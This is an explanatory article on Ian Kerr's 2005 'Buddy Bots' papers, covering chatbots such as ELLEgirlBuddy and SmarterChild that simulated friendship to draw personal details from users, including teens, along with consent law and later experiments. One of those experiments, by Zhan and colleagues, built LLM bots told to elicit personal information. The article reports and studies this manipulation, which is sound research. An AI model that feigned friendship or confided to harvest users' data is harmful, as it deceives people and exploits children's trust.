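# Ian Kerr's "Buddy Bots" papers on friendly chatbots and privacy

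## The papers, their authors and the chatbots they studied

In 2005 the Canadian law professor Ian Kerr published two papers, each with a co-author, about commercial chatbots that companies presented as friends. A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Those in the papers, which Kerr and his co-authors called buddy bots, answered questions on company websites or chatted with teenagers over instant messaging. The papers argued that people come to trust a bot that seems friendly and tell it personal things, which the company behind it records. They also argued that choosing to chat with a bot does not amount to agreeing to be recorded. Both papers appeared 17 years before ChatGPT, and the chatbots they studied were far simpler than today's.

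The University of Ottawa hired Kerr (1965–2019) in 2000 to hold the Canada Research Chair in Ethics, Law and Technology. He came to chatbots from contract law. In 1999 he was asking how the law should treat an agreement that software negotiates and enters without a human watching. Marcus Bornfreund, who co-wrote one of the 2005 papers with him, managed the university's Law and Technology Program. Valerie Steeves, who co-wrote the other, was an assistant professor of criminology there and had already written about online marketing to children.

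### Three texts and their shared evidence

Both papers grew out of an article that Kerr wrote alone, "Bots, Babes and the Californication of Commerce" (2004). In *Journal Articles*, an annotated list on his website, Kerr calls the article his first contribution to On the Identity Trail, a research project on anonymity that he led. The project was large for legal research. Its funding was $1 million a year for four years, according to an Ottawa Citizen profile that McCullagh (2003) reposted in *University of Ottawa's new anonymity research project*.

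The 2004 article traces sales bots to their origins in artificial intelligence and looks at how companies use them to simulate familiarity, sometimes to misdirect customers. Kate Darling, who studies how people relate to robots, reviewed it for Jotwell's *Ian Kerr 1965-2019*, a collection of short pieces in his memory. She takes its central claim to be that companies can use bots for social manipulation, exploiting a friendship-like trust in them in ways that went beyond current thinking on misrepresentation, undue influence and breach of privacy. She thinks few people writing about software and contracts at the time were considering this.

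Kerr and Bornfreund took the argument to a technical readership with *Buddy Bots: How Turing's Fast Friends Are Undermining Consumer Privacy*, published in the December 2005 issue of *Presence: Teleoperators and Virtual Environments* (pages 647 to 655), a journal on virtual reality. According to Kerr's summary, they argue that businesses use cognitive science and artificial intelligence to build characters that gain consumers' trust, and then profile those consumers at length while the characters appear only to chat. They also argue that businesses have collected valuable personal information and private communications this way without lawful consent. They offer some basic consumer protection principles as a remedy.

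The journal printed the title with "Undermining", but Kerr's list and a citation from before publication have "Under-Mining". The hyphen makes a pun on data mining.

In *Virtual Playgrounds and Buddybots*, Steeves and Kerr (2005) wrote about children, particularly tweens, whom they define as kids between nine and 14. They wrote the paper for a workshop at the 2005 Computers, Freedom and Privacy Conference in Seattle, and the *Canadian Journal of Law and Technology* then published it. The first half covers websites where tweens played, and the second covers bots. In a footnote, they credit Bornfreund with the word "BuddyBots" and disclose that many elements of the bot section are excerpts from Kerr's 2004 article.

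That footnote matters because the papers share much of their material, so they cannot be counted as separate investigations that reached the same result. Steeves and Kerr base their account of the bots on one conversation Kerr had with a bot, press reports, and what the bot companies published about their own products. They did not interview or survey any users. Some of the material was already dated by publication, because a larger firm had bought one of the two bot makers and the teen-magazine bot at the centre of the argument had gone offline.

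### Turing's test and a conversation with Nicole

The title refers to Alan Turing, the British mathematician who in 1950 set inventors a challenge now called the Turing test. A person exchanges typed messages with an unseen partner, and a machine passes if it converses well enough that the person takes it for a human. A commercial bot has an easier job, because it can succeed even with people who know it is a program, as long as they enjoy its company and believe its recommendations.

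Kerr and his co-authors point to two fields that help companies with that job. Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the study of how people deal with computers, and Steeves and Kerr describe programmers applying its psychological principles to make automated dealings more appealing and trustworthy. Affective computing detects, imitates or influences human emotion. The bots in the papers imitated emotion and perhaps influenced it, mostly through well-written lines, but the published conversations give no sign that they could detect it.

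Nicole is the example Kerr tried out himself. It was a "vRep", or virtual representative, the name NativeMinds gave to the customer-service and sales bots it built for other companies' websites. Dove had Katie, which answered questions about skin care. Coca-Cola had Hank, which gave information about jobs, and the pet-food brand Iams had Anne. NativeMinds used Nicole on its own site to sell the software that the bot ran on.

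The bot, Nicole, began by asking for Kerr's name and used it in the next line. He asked what vReps were and got a paragraph of sales copy. Then he asked a deliberately vague question about whether vReps were legal. Nicole told him to ask a more specific question if it concerned the legal department, or otherwise to send an email. Kerr joked that the bot dodged questions as well as his best law students.

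He then asked a more specific question about licensing and this time got a proper answer: NativeMinds generally charged by the number of conversations a vRep would hold at once, and also sold enterprise licences with no limit on that number. By now he suspected that the program was picking out keywords, so he tried a compliment. Nicole replied that it was glad he approved and offered to tell him more about the products. When he said he had no more questions, it replied that he must have some.

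Annoyed, Kerr asked whether Nicole even remembered his earlier questions. Nicole replied that it could remember things about him, and things he said, where its programming allowed, and it quoted his licensing question back to him. When he asked how vReps think so fast, it said they use pattern matching, comparing a question with a stock of possible answers and selecting the best fit. Kerr objected that this was not really thinking. Nicole answered that another user had described thinking as neurons firing in random directions, and that circuits could surely do the same. Kerr found that clever and credited the programmers. On reflection, he decided that this picture of thinking leaves out moral thinking, which he expected to matter more as businesses put machines to work in commerce.

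Pattern matching is enough to explain all of this. The word "legal" probably triggered the reply about the legal department, and "licensing" the text about prices. The line about neurons was most likely also a stored answer, written for visitors who ask whether a bot can think. The conversation is therefore weak evidence of machine intelligence, and Kerr does not present it as such evidence. It is better evidence of two design choices. The script pressed a customer to keep talking when he wanted to leave, and the program stored what he had typed and could repeat it word for word. The exchange does not show how long NativeMinds kept the text after Kerr closed the window, or what it did with it.

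### SmarterChild and ELLEgirlBuddy

Customers could ask Nicole questions on a website, whereas the bots of ActiveBuddy, a New York company, appeared in people's contact lists. According to *SmarterChild* (Hsu, 2025), a history for the Computer History Museum, three founders started the company in January 2000 to offer stock quotes, sports scores, weather and similar information through instant messaging. Users of AOL Instant Messenger (AIM) added its bot SmarterChild to their "Buddy List", alongside their friends.

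SmarterChild also ran on pattern matching. Rules searched each message for key words and stored some of them, such as the user's name, for later use. If a word had several meanings, the bot asked which one the user meant. For example, it might ask whether "Java" meant the coffee, the island or the programming language. When no rule fitted, it could turn the user's message into a question, as the 1960s chatbot ELIZA did. The company paid staff in New York to write every answer. They included schoolteachers, book publishers and a rock musician, who spent a weekend writing comebacks for users who swore.

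ActiveBuddy's founders had planned an information service, but they found that 97% of users, many of them teenagers, were just chatting for fun, which the company classed as "inane chat". This evidence that people sought out bots for company is some of the best support for the papers' starting point, because it comes from ActiveBuddy's own experience and was not what it had planned for.

Woods (2002), in *ActiveBuddy Retires SmarterChild on AIM*, reported audience figures from Steve Klein, the chief executive. SmarterChild started in late June 2001 and had reached 8 million different screen names by the following May, purely by word of mouth. One person could hold several screen names, so Klein's figures of over a million users a week and more than four and a half million messages a day are a better guide to the size of the audience. Hsu gives a later peak of over 17 million users and a billion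 queries a month, about seven times the daily traffic Klein reported. Those numbers come from Shawn Carolan, a venture capitalist who later invested in Siri, before it became Apple's assistant.

SmarterChild's popularity did not cover ActiveBuddy's costs. The company had put the bot online as a demonstration for corporate customers, and by Woods's account it withdrew the bot from AIM in 2002 partly because it had become a burden. Staff had to monitor it, and it drew many more users than the bots that clients were paying for, so the company was competing with itself. SmarterChild remained available on MSN Messenger and the web. ActiveBuddy also tried charging users $10 a year, though Techdirt's *Would You Pay To IM A Bot?* doubted that anyone would see a reason to pay it. Microsoft bought the company, by then called Colloquis, in 2006.

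ActiveBuddy's main business was advertising. *IM Marketing Picks up Steam* (2002), a trade-press report, lists eBay, Ford and AOL Time Warner among its clients. ActiveBuddy built each of them a bot that talked about a product. Ford's bot promoted an adventure series that Ford sponsored, and another shared Oscar-season gossip and directed users to entertainment magazines.

Steeves and Kerr describe the life story given to ELLEgirlBuddy, a bot that went live on 19 February 2002 for the teen magazine *ELLEgirl*. The bot presented itself as a red-haired 16-year-old girl who lived in San Francisco with her parents and older brother. She liked kickboxing and French class, and her favourite book was *The Catcher in the Rye*. She hoped to design handbags, run a bookstore café and work as a foreign correspondent. The bot spelled words the way a teenager would in messages, confided a crush on a kickboxing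 instructor, and sometimes brought up worries about body image. In a sample from the *Los Angeles Times*, it writes that it likes to curl up with a book and a mocha, then adds "u?" to ask about the reader. It occasionally suggested reading *ELLEgirl*.

Judy Koutsky, who oversaw the magazine's website, said in *IM Marketing Picks up Steam* that February traffic had risen 83 percent over January, that the first half of March had brought 50 percent more subscriptions than all of February, and that over half the girls who tried the bot came back. These figures come from a satisfied client in the first weeks of a launch, and the bot was running for only the last ten days of February, so they cannot show how much of the growth it caused. Koutsky credited the success to the personality her team had made up, and said that teens who went online to talk to the bot were "also talking to a friend".

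Chris Bray, a vice president at ActiveBuddy, told WNYC Studios that the bots were meant to deliver information and services, not to be online friends. His interviewer, Brooke Gladstone, had asked SmarterChild whether it was alive. It said no, it was a robot, and when she asked what a robot was, it tried to sell her a T-shirt. Bray explained that the replies were meant to prompt users to try different things and to keep the conversation going, which had proved popular with a mostly younger audience. His description of the bots as an information service fits ELLEgirlBuddy badly, because the client was paying for a bot that would act as a friend.

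It is uncertain how many girls confided in ELLEgirlBuddy. Steeves and Kerr write that teenagers did so "by the millions", but they give no source for this, and their footnote to the sentence records only that ActiveBuddy had retired the bot. Woods's report ranked it behind SmarterChild and gave no figure. Millions of people certainly talked to ActiveBuddy's bots taken together.

### The children's websites

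Steeves and Kerr discuss the bots at the end of their review of five websites that tweens had named as favourites. Marketers had good reason to build such sites, since by one industry estimate Canadian tweens spent $1.7 billion a year of their own money and influenced about twelve times as much family spending.

On Neopets, children looked after virtual pets and bought them food and toys with a currency called Neopoints. Children could play without an account, but they had to register to earn points. To register, they gave their full name, email address, date of birth, gender, city and postal code, and accepted 18 screens of terms. They could then earn points by filling in market surveys. A 2002 survey covered favourite chocolate bars and cereals, breakfast habits, education and ethnic background, and included a list of 60 interests to tick, among them gambling, cigars, beer and liquor. Children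 could also earn 250 points by signing up with a service that would help old friends find them at their new email address. The service passed their old and new addresses to email marketers.

Children had to register to take Tickle's quizzes, so the site could match their answers with a first and last name, gender, date of birth, postal code, education and relationship status. On the site's predecessor, Emode, a 14-year-old called Jenna took a personality test and learned that she valued her image. The site then recommended that she visit a diet company, one of its advertisers. Tickle's privacy policy described all this as a "voluntary relationship" in which the company listened to who its users were.

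Candystand belonged to Kraft, and every game on it featured the company's Lifesavers sweets. In one, players bowled a virtual ball at a group of them. The commercial purpose was easier to see than on Neopets or Tickle. Steeves and Kerr note that the site also had video poker, with the sound of falling coins. Beer.com, popular with tween and teenage boys, asked new members how many beers they drank a week. Boys who entered an age under 18 got a message that they must be old enough to drink, but they could then go back, change the birthdate and finish registering.

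Barbie.com comes closest to the bots. Girls could dress a doll, name a baby in Barbie's circle of friends, email their parents a wish list of products, and sing along with Barbie to a song about friendship. For $1.99, Barbie would phone a girl to wish her happy birthday or tell her a bedtime story, which the site advertised as a call from "your best friend". Steeves and Kerr argue that this teaches children to trust a brand and count it among their friends. The website's Barbie followed a script and didn't respond to what a girl said, whereas ELLEgirlBuddy answered girls and asked them questions. In Steeves and Kerr's view, this perfected the relationship between child and brand, because a virtual person could suggest what clothes to wear, what films to see and what to buy.

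## How a friendly chatbot gathers personal information

ELLEgirlBuddy asked girls about themselves, and their answers went to the company that ran it. Steeves and Kerr build their main argument on that. They make it in about a page and don't number the steps, but there are five:

1. Marketing works when people trust whoever is recommending the product.
2. A bot that imitates a friend gains that trust.
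3. People tell a partner they trust things they would not put on a form.
4. The bot logs what they say, and the company builds a profile of each user from the logs.
5. The profile makes the imitation of friendship better, so users say more and the profile grows.

They write that this cycle "could turn vicious". As AI improves, they expect it to give advertisers new ways to target people and to allow "more sinister forms of surveillance".

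Marketing explains why a company would pay for such a bot, but the privacy problem does not depend on it, because a bot can log personal details even if nobody buys what it recommends. The argument depends much more on whether friendliness makes people trust the bot, and whether that trust leads them to talk about themselves.

### The sample message and the company's statements

In the sample message about the book and the mocha, ELLEgirlBuddy first writes that it loves making its own clothes by shrinking Gap T-shirts and adding ribbons. It then mentions its crush on the kickboxing instructor, Gabe, and ends with "u?"

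The bot's confidences were invented, so the company gave up nothing private by sharing them. The sample ends with the question and doesn't include a girl's reply, but a girl who answered in the same spirit would say what she wears, where she shops, what she does after school and perhaps whom she likes. A fashion magazine could ask about shopping in a survey, but it would have trouble asking about a crush. Steeves and Kerr describe this as an exchange, in which the bot offers anecdotes about its family, body and personal life in return for whatever the user shares. Psychologists call this pattern reciprocal self-disclosure.

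To show that ActiveBuddy wanted its bots to befriend users, Steeves and Kerr quote a statement that the bots would become users' "actual friends." Users would then take a bot's recommendation as seriously as a friend's advice to buy a Volvo. The statement describes an ambition, which ActiveBuddy's Chris Bray denied on the radio.

Steeves and Kerr also quote a description of "user logs" that would let the bots retrieve information about users and understand their emotions and schedules. They say ActiveBuddy was still developing these logs. The company's privacy policy gives a milder reason for collecting information, "in order to enhance your experience". Steeves and Kerr think the real purpose was to trick users into believing they were chatting with friends, though the policy's phrase could equally describe remembering a user's name.

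These documents are fairly good evidence that ActiveBuddy kept what people typed, but much weaker evidence about the effect on users. Steeves and Kerr did not measure how much anyone disclosed, compare a friendly bot with a neutral one, or examine a profile.

### Calo's opposing evidence

Some psychological research suggests otherwise. In *People Can Be So Fake* (2009), Ryan Calo, then at Stanford Law School, collected studies in which people reacted to human-like machines as though someone were in the room. He argued that such machines make people feel observed and evaluated, and that this can harm privacy even if the machine collects no information.

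Kerr's best evidence on disclosure is an experiment that Lee Sproull and colleagues published in 1996. They asked students to try a computer program for career guidance. Half answered its questions on an ordinary text screen, and the other half answered a talking face. The researchers took care that everyone knew the face was simulated and that no human would see the answers. Even so, the students with the face presented themselves more favourably, took longer and revealed less. They also skipped parts of the survey, which suggested to the researchers that they were avoiding personal questions.

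Calo also describes an experiment by Raoul Rickenberg and Byron Reeves, who put an animated character on two commercial websites. When the character seemed to watch what people did, they were most anxious and completed fewer tasks, but they also said they trusted the website most. This complicates Steeves and Kerr's argument, which moves directly from trust to disclosure, because people can apparently trust a website more while feeling less at ease on it.

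Neither experiment tested anything like ELLEgirlBuddy, which had no face or voice. In Sproull's experiment people disclosed more to the text screen, so the result may even favour a text bot. But that screen had no personality, and a career survey can make people worry about being judged in a way that a chat about clothes with a supposed 16-year-old may not.

Calo cites Kerr's work without disputing it. In *People Can Be So Fake*, he credits Kerr with the ELLEgirlBuddy example and lists him among scholars who worry about technology because it gathers information. In *Peeping HALs*, Calo (2010) retells Kerr's argument at more length, including the claim that the bot used its records to deepen the bond with each user, and then adds the feeling of being watched as a further threat. He does not try to settle when a human-like machine will lead people to reveal more and when it will make them hold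 back.

### Experiments with warm chatbots

A more direct test came twenty years after the papers, in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned 502 adults to chat with one of 12 bots. They made the bots by giving four different sets of instructions to each of three freely available large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Participants could choose their own topics and learned the full purpose only afterwards. A program then counted the personal details in each conversation, searching for 103 kinds.

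| Bot's instructions | Personal details obtained | Conversations in which people expressed discomfort | Share of 40 people confirmed to have given false details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat as usual | Fewest | Not reported | 7.5% |
| Ask openly for personal information | Most | 33.6% | 40% |
| Answer the user's request, then ask | Most (no significant difference from asking openly) | 19% | 42.5% |
| Answer, sympathise, tell short stories, promise confidentiality and ask | In between | None | 10% |

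The warm bot obtained more personal details than the ordinary one (p < 0.001), but the ordinary one seldom asked for any. A better test of warmth is to compare the warm bot with the one that answered users and then asked for details. The two had the same task and asked about equally often, but the warm bot also offered sympathy, stories and reassurance, and it obtained fewer details.

In this experiment, friendliness therefore made people more comfortable and, it seems, more truthful, but it did not make them say more. People trusted the warm bot about as much as the ordinary one, and one participant wrote that it felt like chatting with a friend on a messaging app. With the blunter bots, some people gave made-up names or only a vague location. A company building profiles might well prefer a shorter but more accurate record.

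Zhan and colleagues also compared a chat with a form. They offered 50 other people an optional form and told them filling it in would make a chatbot more personal. Only 12 (24%) gave any information. Three completed every field, and all three gave false answers. Of the 43 people who talked to the warm bot running on the largest model, 40 (93%) disclosed something personal.

The chats also produced fuller answers than the form did. Someone who asked the warm bot for honeymoon advice told it how the couple had met at 16, and that their mother still disapproved. Three people answered the form's open question, and one of them wrote that they liked country music.

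This supports the claim that people will say things in a chat that they leave off a form. It does not show that friendship is the reason, because the bot that only answered and then asked did just as well, with 39 of 40. The form was also easy to skip. Neopets got children to finish long surveys by rewarding them with points, so companies had other ways to get people to fill in a form.

Two studies suggest that ELLEgirlBuddy's habit of confiding first would encourage users to disclose more. In an experiment by Moon, published in 2000 and cited in *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026), people told a computer more about themselves after it had disclosed something. In a three-week study by Lee and colleagues, summarised in *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a chatbot's disclosures drew deeper ones from users. The effect seems to depend on whether the disclosure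 is relevant and appropriate. A few of Zhan's participants found the warm bot's stories inauthentic, and one told it that it was just an AI. ELLEgirlBuddy's crush on a kickboxing instructor would probably seem more natural in a chat between teenagers.

Calo's evidence and these results can both be right. A face on the screen may remind people that others could judge them, while a text bot may feel safer than a person. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) suggests that people tell chatbots sensitive things because they feel anonymous and free from social judgement. One of Calo's own examples fits this explanation. SGT Star, a virtual recruiter on the US Army's website, recorded every chat. At the time, gay soldiers could serve only if they kept their orientation to themselves. Calo imagines a recruit asking the bot about that policy when he might not ask a human recruiter.

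*Chatting with Confidants or Corporations* (2026) puts more weight on friendship and warns that a feeling of intimacy may make people less guarded. The difference matters for Steeves and Kerr's argument. If people confide in a bot because it isn't a person, companies would still collect the information, but the bot's imitation of a friend would matter less. An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the bot's face and warmth independently, keeping the questions the same, and counting only true disclosures. Neither Sproull's team nor Zhan's ran such an experiment.

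### Memory and the vicious cycle

Steeves and Kerr say that the profile makes the bot a better friend, but they conflate two ways this could happen. The bot could remember what a user told it and bring it up later, or the company could study everyone's conversations and improve the bot for all users. The user logs they describe were for retrieving facts about a particular person, but their warning about the cycle concerns mining "massive amounts" of data to imitate friendship better.

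The bots of 2002 remembered little about a user beyond a name, some key words or a sentence to repeat. Steeves and Kerr put "learn" in quotation marks when they write that the bots learned about a child. Conversations could improve a bot for everyone only if staff used them to write better lines, which was slow.

Chatbots now remember people much better, and Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested what difference this makes in *Tailored to you* (2026), a study whose plan they registered in advance. For five days, 992 adults spent 15 to 20 minutes a day talking to a language model about their relationships. One group's model had no record of earlier conversations, a second group's received summaries of them, and a third group's received a description of the user drawn from a questionnaire.

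People noticed when the model had information about them. As the days passed, they felt closer to it and rated their conversations as deeper, but both increases were just as large with the model that retained no information.

The transcripts gave slightly more support for the cycle. The number of disclosures rose from day to day in every group, and rose faster when the model had memory. The average count was 3.34 with memory and 3.04 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance after correction (p = 0.052). This part of the analysis was exploratory, so the result should be tested in another trial before anyone relies on it.

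On this evidence, a bot gets people to open up mainly by talking to them repeatedly, and remembering them adds little. That weakens the cycle, but it also means a company could collect more and more information from its users without a sophisticated profile.

The trial was a mild test, however. The researchers chose the topics, and the study lasted less than a week. They also instructed the model not to escalate the emotional content of conversations, which it had sometimes done in a pilot. A company selling friendship might not have given that instruction. Akbulut and colleagues also cite a trial by Kirk and colleagues in which access to past chats made people more likely to see the AI as a friend than as a tool. Memory may therefore help a chatbot imitate friendship better without drawing out much more information, and the cycle requires both.

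Some evidence suggests that a better system gets more personal information out of everyone. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, the largest model obtained more personal details than the two smaller ones. People did not rate it as a greater privacy risk, though they were more likely to feel that it asked for too much. Steeves and Kerr's cycle depends on conversations with earlier users making the system better, but the experiment cannot show whether this had happened with the largest model, because the researchers used existing models.

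### Logs that no human reads

Some legal writers would say that logging a conversation doesn't invade anyone's privacy until a person reads the log. Calo quotes the American judge Richard Posner, who wrote in December 2005, the month *Buddy Bots* appeared, that machine collection and processing of data cannot in itself invade privacy because a computer is not a sentient being. Posner was defending the sifting of data by intelligence agencies, but his reasoning would also apply to chatbots. Eric Goldman, a law professor, imagined a computer that generates a list of Latino men with AIDS and discards it before anyone sees it. He sees no harm in this because it changes nobody's life.

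Kerr (2019) replies to this view in *Schrödinger's Robot*. He starts from the idea that privacy is a relation in which a person loses some privacy when another party comes to know things about her. Under the theory he adopts, called epistemic privacy, this loss depends on the other party's state of knowledge. Kerr argues that some machines already form beliefs about people by reliable methods, and that these beliefs amount to knowledge even though the machines are not conscious. Machines can also act on such beliefs automatically, in ways that affect people's opportunities. He concludes that a machine can diminish someone's privacy without any human being involved.

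Kerr calls this a modest claim. He argues that people can lose privacy to a machine, but leaves open when that loss is wrong or harmful.

The word "belief" is the most doubtful part of the argument. Anyone who thinks beliefs require a mind will reject the argument there. The word also fits some machines better than others. Kerr applies it to robots that find their way around, which have to build up a picture of their surroundings and act on it. Nicole's memory was more like a notebook. A bot that recorded a girl's interest in kickboxing and chose its next suggestion to match would be a stronger case for using the word.

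Steeves and Kerr could have given a simpler answer in 2005. Goldman's list disappears without affecting anyone, but Steeves and Kerr describe profiles that companies keep and use to shape a user's later conversations. If they are right, the profile changes the user's experience even if nobody at the company looks at it, and no theory of machine belief is necessary. The company can also look at the profile later. ActiveBuddy's staff probably did read some of the chats, since they had to monitor SmarterChild.

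## Why choosing to chat is not consent, and how the law treats children

ActiveBuddy defended its bots by saying that nobody had to talk to them. Steve Klein, the chief executive, said in an interview that the company did not want to wreck instant messaging with unwanted advertising, as spam had damaged email. Its bots waited for users to write first, which the company called a "fully opt-in, pull model". Users also decided what to say.

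Steeves and Kerr credit the company for not pushing messages at people, but argue that a conversation is not truly voluntary without informed consent. Klein was responding to a complaint about interruptions, while Steeves and Kerr are concerned with the records the company keeps. A girl who opens a chat agrees to receive replies, but not to let the company keep what she says and build a profile from it, just as someone who phones a shop has not agreed to be recorded.

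Users also had less control than the defence implies. They started the chats, but ActiveBuddy wrote its bots' lines to keep users talking, and ELLEgirlBuddy asked its own questions.

### The bots and the Canadian Code

To show what consent would require, Steeves and Kerr used the Canadian Code of Practice for Consumer Protection in Electronic Commerce, a set of benchmarks for companies that deal with consumers online. Its privacy rules are the Canadian Standards Association's version of fair information principles, published in 1996 as a Model Code.

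Under the Code, companies should give customers enough truthful, plainly worded information to make an informed choice about a transaction, and should not mislead them in marketing. Steeves and Kerr think many users would not have understood what they were taking part in, so the marketing was arguably misleading. SmarterChild did not pose as a human, so if the bots misled people, they more likely did so about the records or the reason for the friendliness. It is also debatable whether a free chat is a "transaction".

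A company must also state why it is collecting personal information, either beforehand or at the time. The closest ActiveBuddy came was a phrase in its privacy policy about enhancing the user's experience, which Steeves and Kerr call disingenuous. This is their best-supported charge, because even if the company meant the phrase sincerely, users couldn't learn from it that the company was logging their conversations or that its main business was advertising.

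The third rule requires a person's knowledge and consent. Steeves and Kerr write that most consumers did not know the bots logged their conversations and would have refused if they had known. They cite no survey for either claim, and the second is doubtful because some users might have accepted logging in return for a bot that remembered them. But the argument depends only on the first claim, since people cannot consent to something they don't know about.

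The Code also lets companies collect only the information they need for the stated purpose, and use it only for that purpose. Logging every conversation looks excessive, but a purpose as vague as ActiveBuddy's sets no real limit, because almost any remark might help a bot "enhance" a chat.

Finally, messages to children must not exploit their "credulity, lack of experience or sense of loyalty". Steeves and Kerr say that ELLEgirlBuddy might plausibly have done this by trading confidences with girls. They expected ActiveBuddy to reply, again, that users chose the topics. The company could also have pointed out that the Code counts only people under 13 as children, while *ELLEgirl* was a magazine for teenagers. Steeves and Kerr respond in a footnote that the bot arguably did target younger girls.

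The Code was voluntary, so a company could ignore it without breaking any law, and Steeves and Kerr did not know whether it would ever become binding. They are inconsistent about whether the bots broke it. They say ActiveBuddy clearly failed to respect several of the privacy rules, but end the discussion by setting aside whether ELLEgirlBuddy or Nicole violated any consumer protection principle and calling for further study. In the paper's conclusion, they describe a "clear violation" of fair information principles affecting millions, "if not billions", of people.

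Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that ActiveBuddy's stated purpose was too vague for anyone to consent to profiling based on it. They quote no privacy policy from NativeMinds, so this finding does not extend to its chatbot, Nicole.

The "Buddy Bots" papers could have made a stronger legal argument. The Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), Canada's privacy law for businesses, includes the Model Code as a schedule, which made its privacy principles binding on companies the Act covered. Enforcing them against a company in New York would have been harder.

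A clearer notice would have answered most of these complaints. If ActiveBuddy had said at the start of each chat that it kept every word and used the record for marketing, an adult who carried on would have had little to object to under the Code. Kerr later argued that even this kind of agreement can fall short of real consent. He and three colleagues wrote *Soft Surveillance, Hard Consent*, which the law professor Margot Kaminski describes in Jotwell. They argued that consent should be real and continuous, and that companies and governments exploit people's cognitive biases to get them to "volunteer" information they would rather protect. One of their examples is a Canadian airport notice that let passengers choose between volunteering for a search and missing their flight.

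### Bots that can make contracts

Besides putting privacy at risk, a bot could commit people to a contract. Several provinces, including Ontario and British Columbia, had adopted a section of the Uniform Electronic Commerce Act that lets a person and an "electronic agent" form a contract by interacting. A bot could therefore win a customer's trust, recommend a product and complete the sale without any employee taking part.

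Steeves and Kerr argued that the legislation did not address bots that companies designed to seem believable and trustworthy. They asked whether the law should treat such bots like people during a negotiation. They did not describe a case in which a buddy bot sold anything this way, so this part of the paper is a warning about what the statutes allowed.

### Children's privacy law in 2005

The United States Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) in 1998, two years after a campaign group's report on online marketing to children. The law requires operators of commercial children's websites to get "verifiable" consent from a parent before collecting personal information from a child under 13.

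The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces COPPA, required operators to use a more reliable method of verifying parental consent if they passed a child's information to others than if they kept it for internal use. Internal use included marketing to a child based on that child's own preferences. Steeves and Kerr object that this treats watching children play, in order to sell them things, as nearly harmless. Their objection applies particularly well to buddy bots, because a company can use a child's profile in the bot's next conversation without giving it to anyone else.

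PIPEDA had no special rules for children. Under the Privacy Commissioner's guide, a guardian could consent for a minor. Steeves and Kerr reasoned from contract law that a court would probably require a parent's consent for anyone under 18. The Commissioner's office now holds that children under 13 cannot meaningfully consent, except in rare cases.

Both laws relied on people reading privacy policies. Steeves and Kerr cite a 2003 survey by Joseph Turow, in which 57% of American adults wrongly believed that a website with a privacy policy would not share their information. Of the 47% who said policies were easy to understand, two-thirds held the same false belief. Children were even less likely to read the policies, which they found long and boring. They agreed to them to enter a contest or win a prize.

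Age limits didn't work well either. If a child under 13 tried to register at Candystand, the sweets site, it asked for a parent's email address. As on Beer.com, the child could go back and change the birthdate. Steeves and Kerr saw that stricter checks would create another problem, because a website can only be sure who is a child if every user proves their age, which would itself be "a massive invasion of online privacy".

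They also cite the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, on brokers who were still selling lists of children, including preschoolers, as a sign that the laws had failed. This is weaker evidence because preschoolers rarely fill in web forms. The brokers probably got those names from parents or offline records, which COPPA does not cover.

### The rules in late 2026

COPPA still covers only children under 13, and many websites that attract both children and adults still rely on users to state their own ages, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Encourages Use of Technologies for Age Verification in COPPA Statement* (2026). The FTC has updated its rule under the Act, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply. The law firm McDermott's summary, *FTC issues COPPA Policy Statement*, mentions new transparency requirements and limits on sharing data. Limits on sharing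 would do little to protect a child if a buddy bot's owner kept the child's profile for its own use.

Canada has not yet replaced PIPEDA. The government introduced Bill C-36 in June 2026, after two earlier reform bills died in Parliament. Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026) describes the new bill as still based on consent. Companies would normally need express consent, but MLT Aikins' *Implications of Canada’s proposed privacy overhaul Bill C-36 for organizations* lists new exceptions for "business activities" and "legitimate interests". A chatbot company would probably argue that one of these exceptions covers its logs.

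The bill goes further than PIPEDA for children. Organisations would have to meet a higher standard when handling children's information, and the regulator would have to consider children's best interests, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains. Fines could reach $25 million or 5% of global revenue. The bill was still before Parliament in late October, according to *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 280* (Geist, 2026). Michael Geist, a law professor who was Kerr's colleague at Ottawa, estimates that it would take effect in about 2030, as reported in Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026).

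Canada's Privacy Commissioner has written a Children's Privacy Code and is accepting comments until 20 January 2027, according to the office's *Consultation on the development of a Children’s Privacy Code*. PIPEDA does not allow the Commissioner to make the code enforceable, so for now it has the same weakness as the code that Steeves and Kerr relied on. Bill C-36 would also transfer oversight of businesses to a new commissioner, according to Gowling WLG, another law firm. The office that wrote the children's code would then no longer supervise the companies the code is meant for.

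The people and organisations consulted by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada shared several of Steeves and Kerr's concerns. According to the Office's summary, they thought consent and transparency were not enough to protect children. Their examples of risky design included rewards for disclosing data, which Neopets offered, and "simulated affection" that nudges children into saying too much, much like the complaint about ELLEgirlBuddy.

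### The dispute over age checks

The dilemma Steeves and Kerr described in 2005 has become a practical problem for regulators. Companies worried that collecting data to check a user's age could break COPPA, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. In February 2026 the FTC announced that it would not take action against operators that collect personal information solely to check age. Companies must comply with the rest of the rule to benefit, according to the law firm Davis Polk. State attorneys general can also enforce COPPA, and the FTC's promise does not bind them.

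In Canada the dispute is about Bill C-34, which would bar people under 16 from holding social media accounts. Geist told a parliamentary committee on 1 December 2026 that tens of millions of Canadians might have to prove their age as a result. *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (Geist, 2026) describes the two usual methods. Users can hand over identity documents, which thieves might steal from the company that checks them, or take a face scan that estimates their age. A scan cannot reliably tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old, so many young adults would have to show identification anyway. Scans are also less accurate for some racialised groups. Geist adds that many children in Australia and the United Kingdom are already getting around the checks.

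Members of the governing party have defended the bill as an "earned exemption model", under which platforms could escape the restrictions by becoming safer. But Geist (2026) points out in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* that the bill does not define the criteria for an exemption, and the commission that would grant one doesn't exist yet, so users would have to prove their age before any platform could be exempted. France's Constitutional Council struck down the core of a similar law in August 2026, and the Canadian Privacy Law Blog's *Why Bill C-34’s Social Media Ban for Kids Is Unconstitutional* (2026) predicts much the same outcome under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms.

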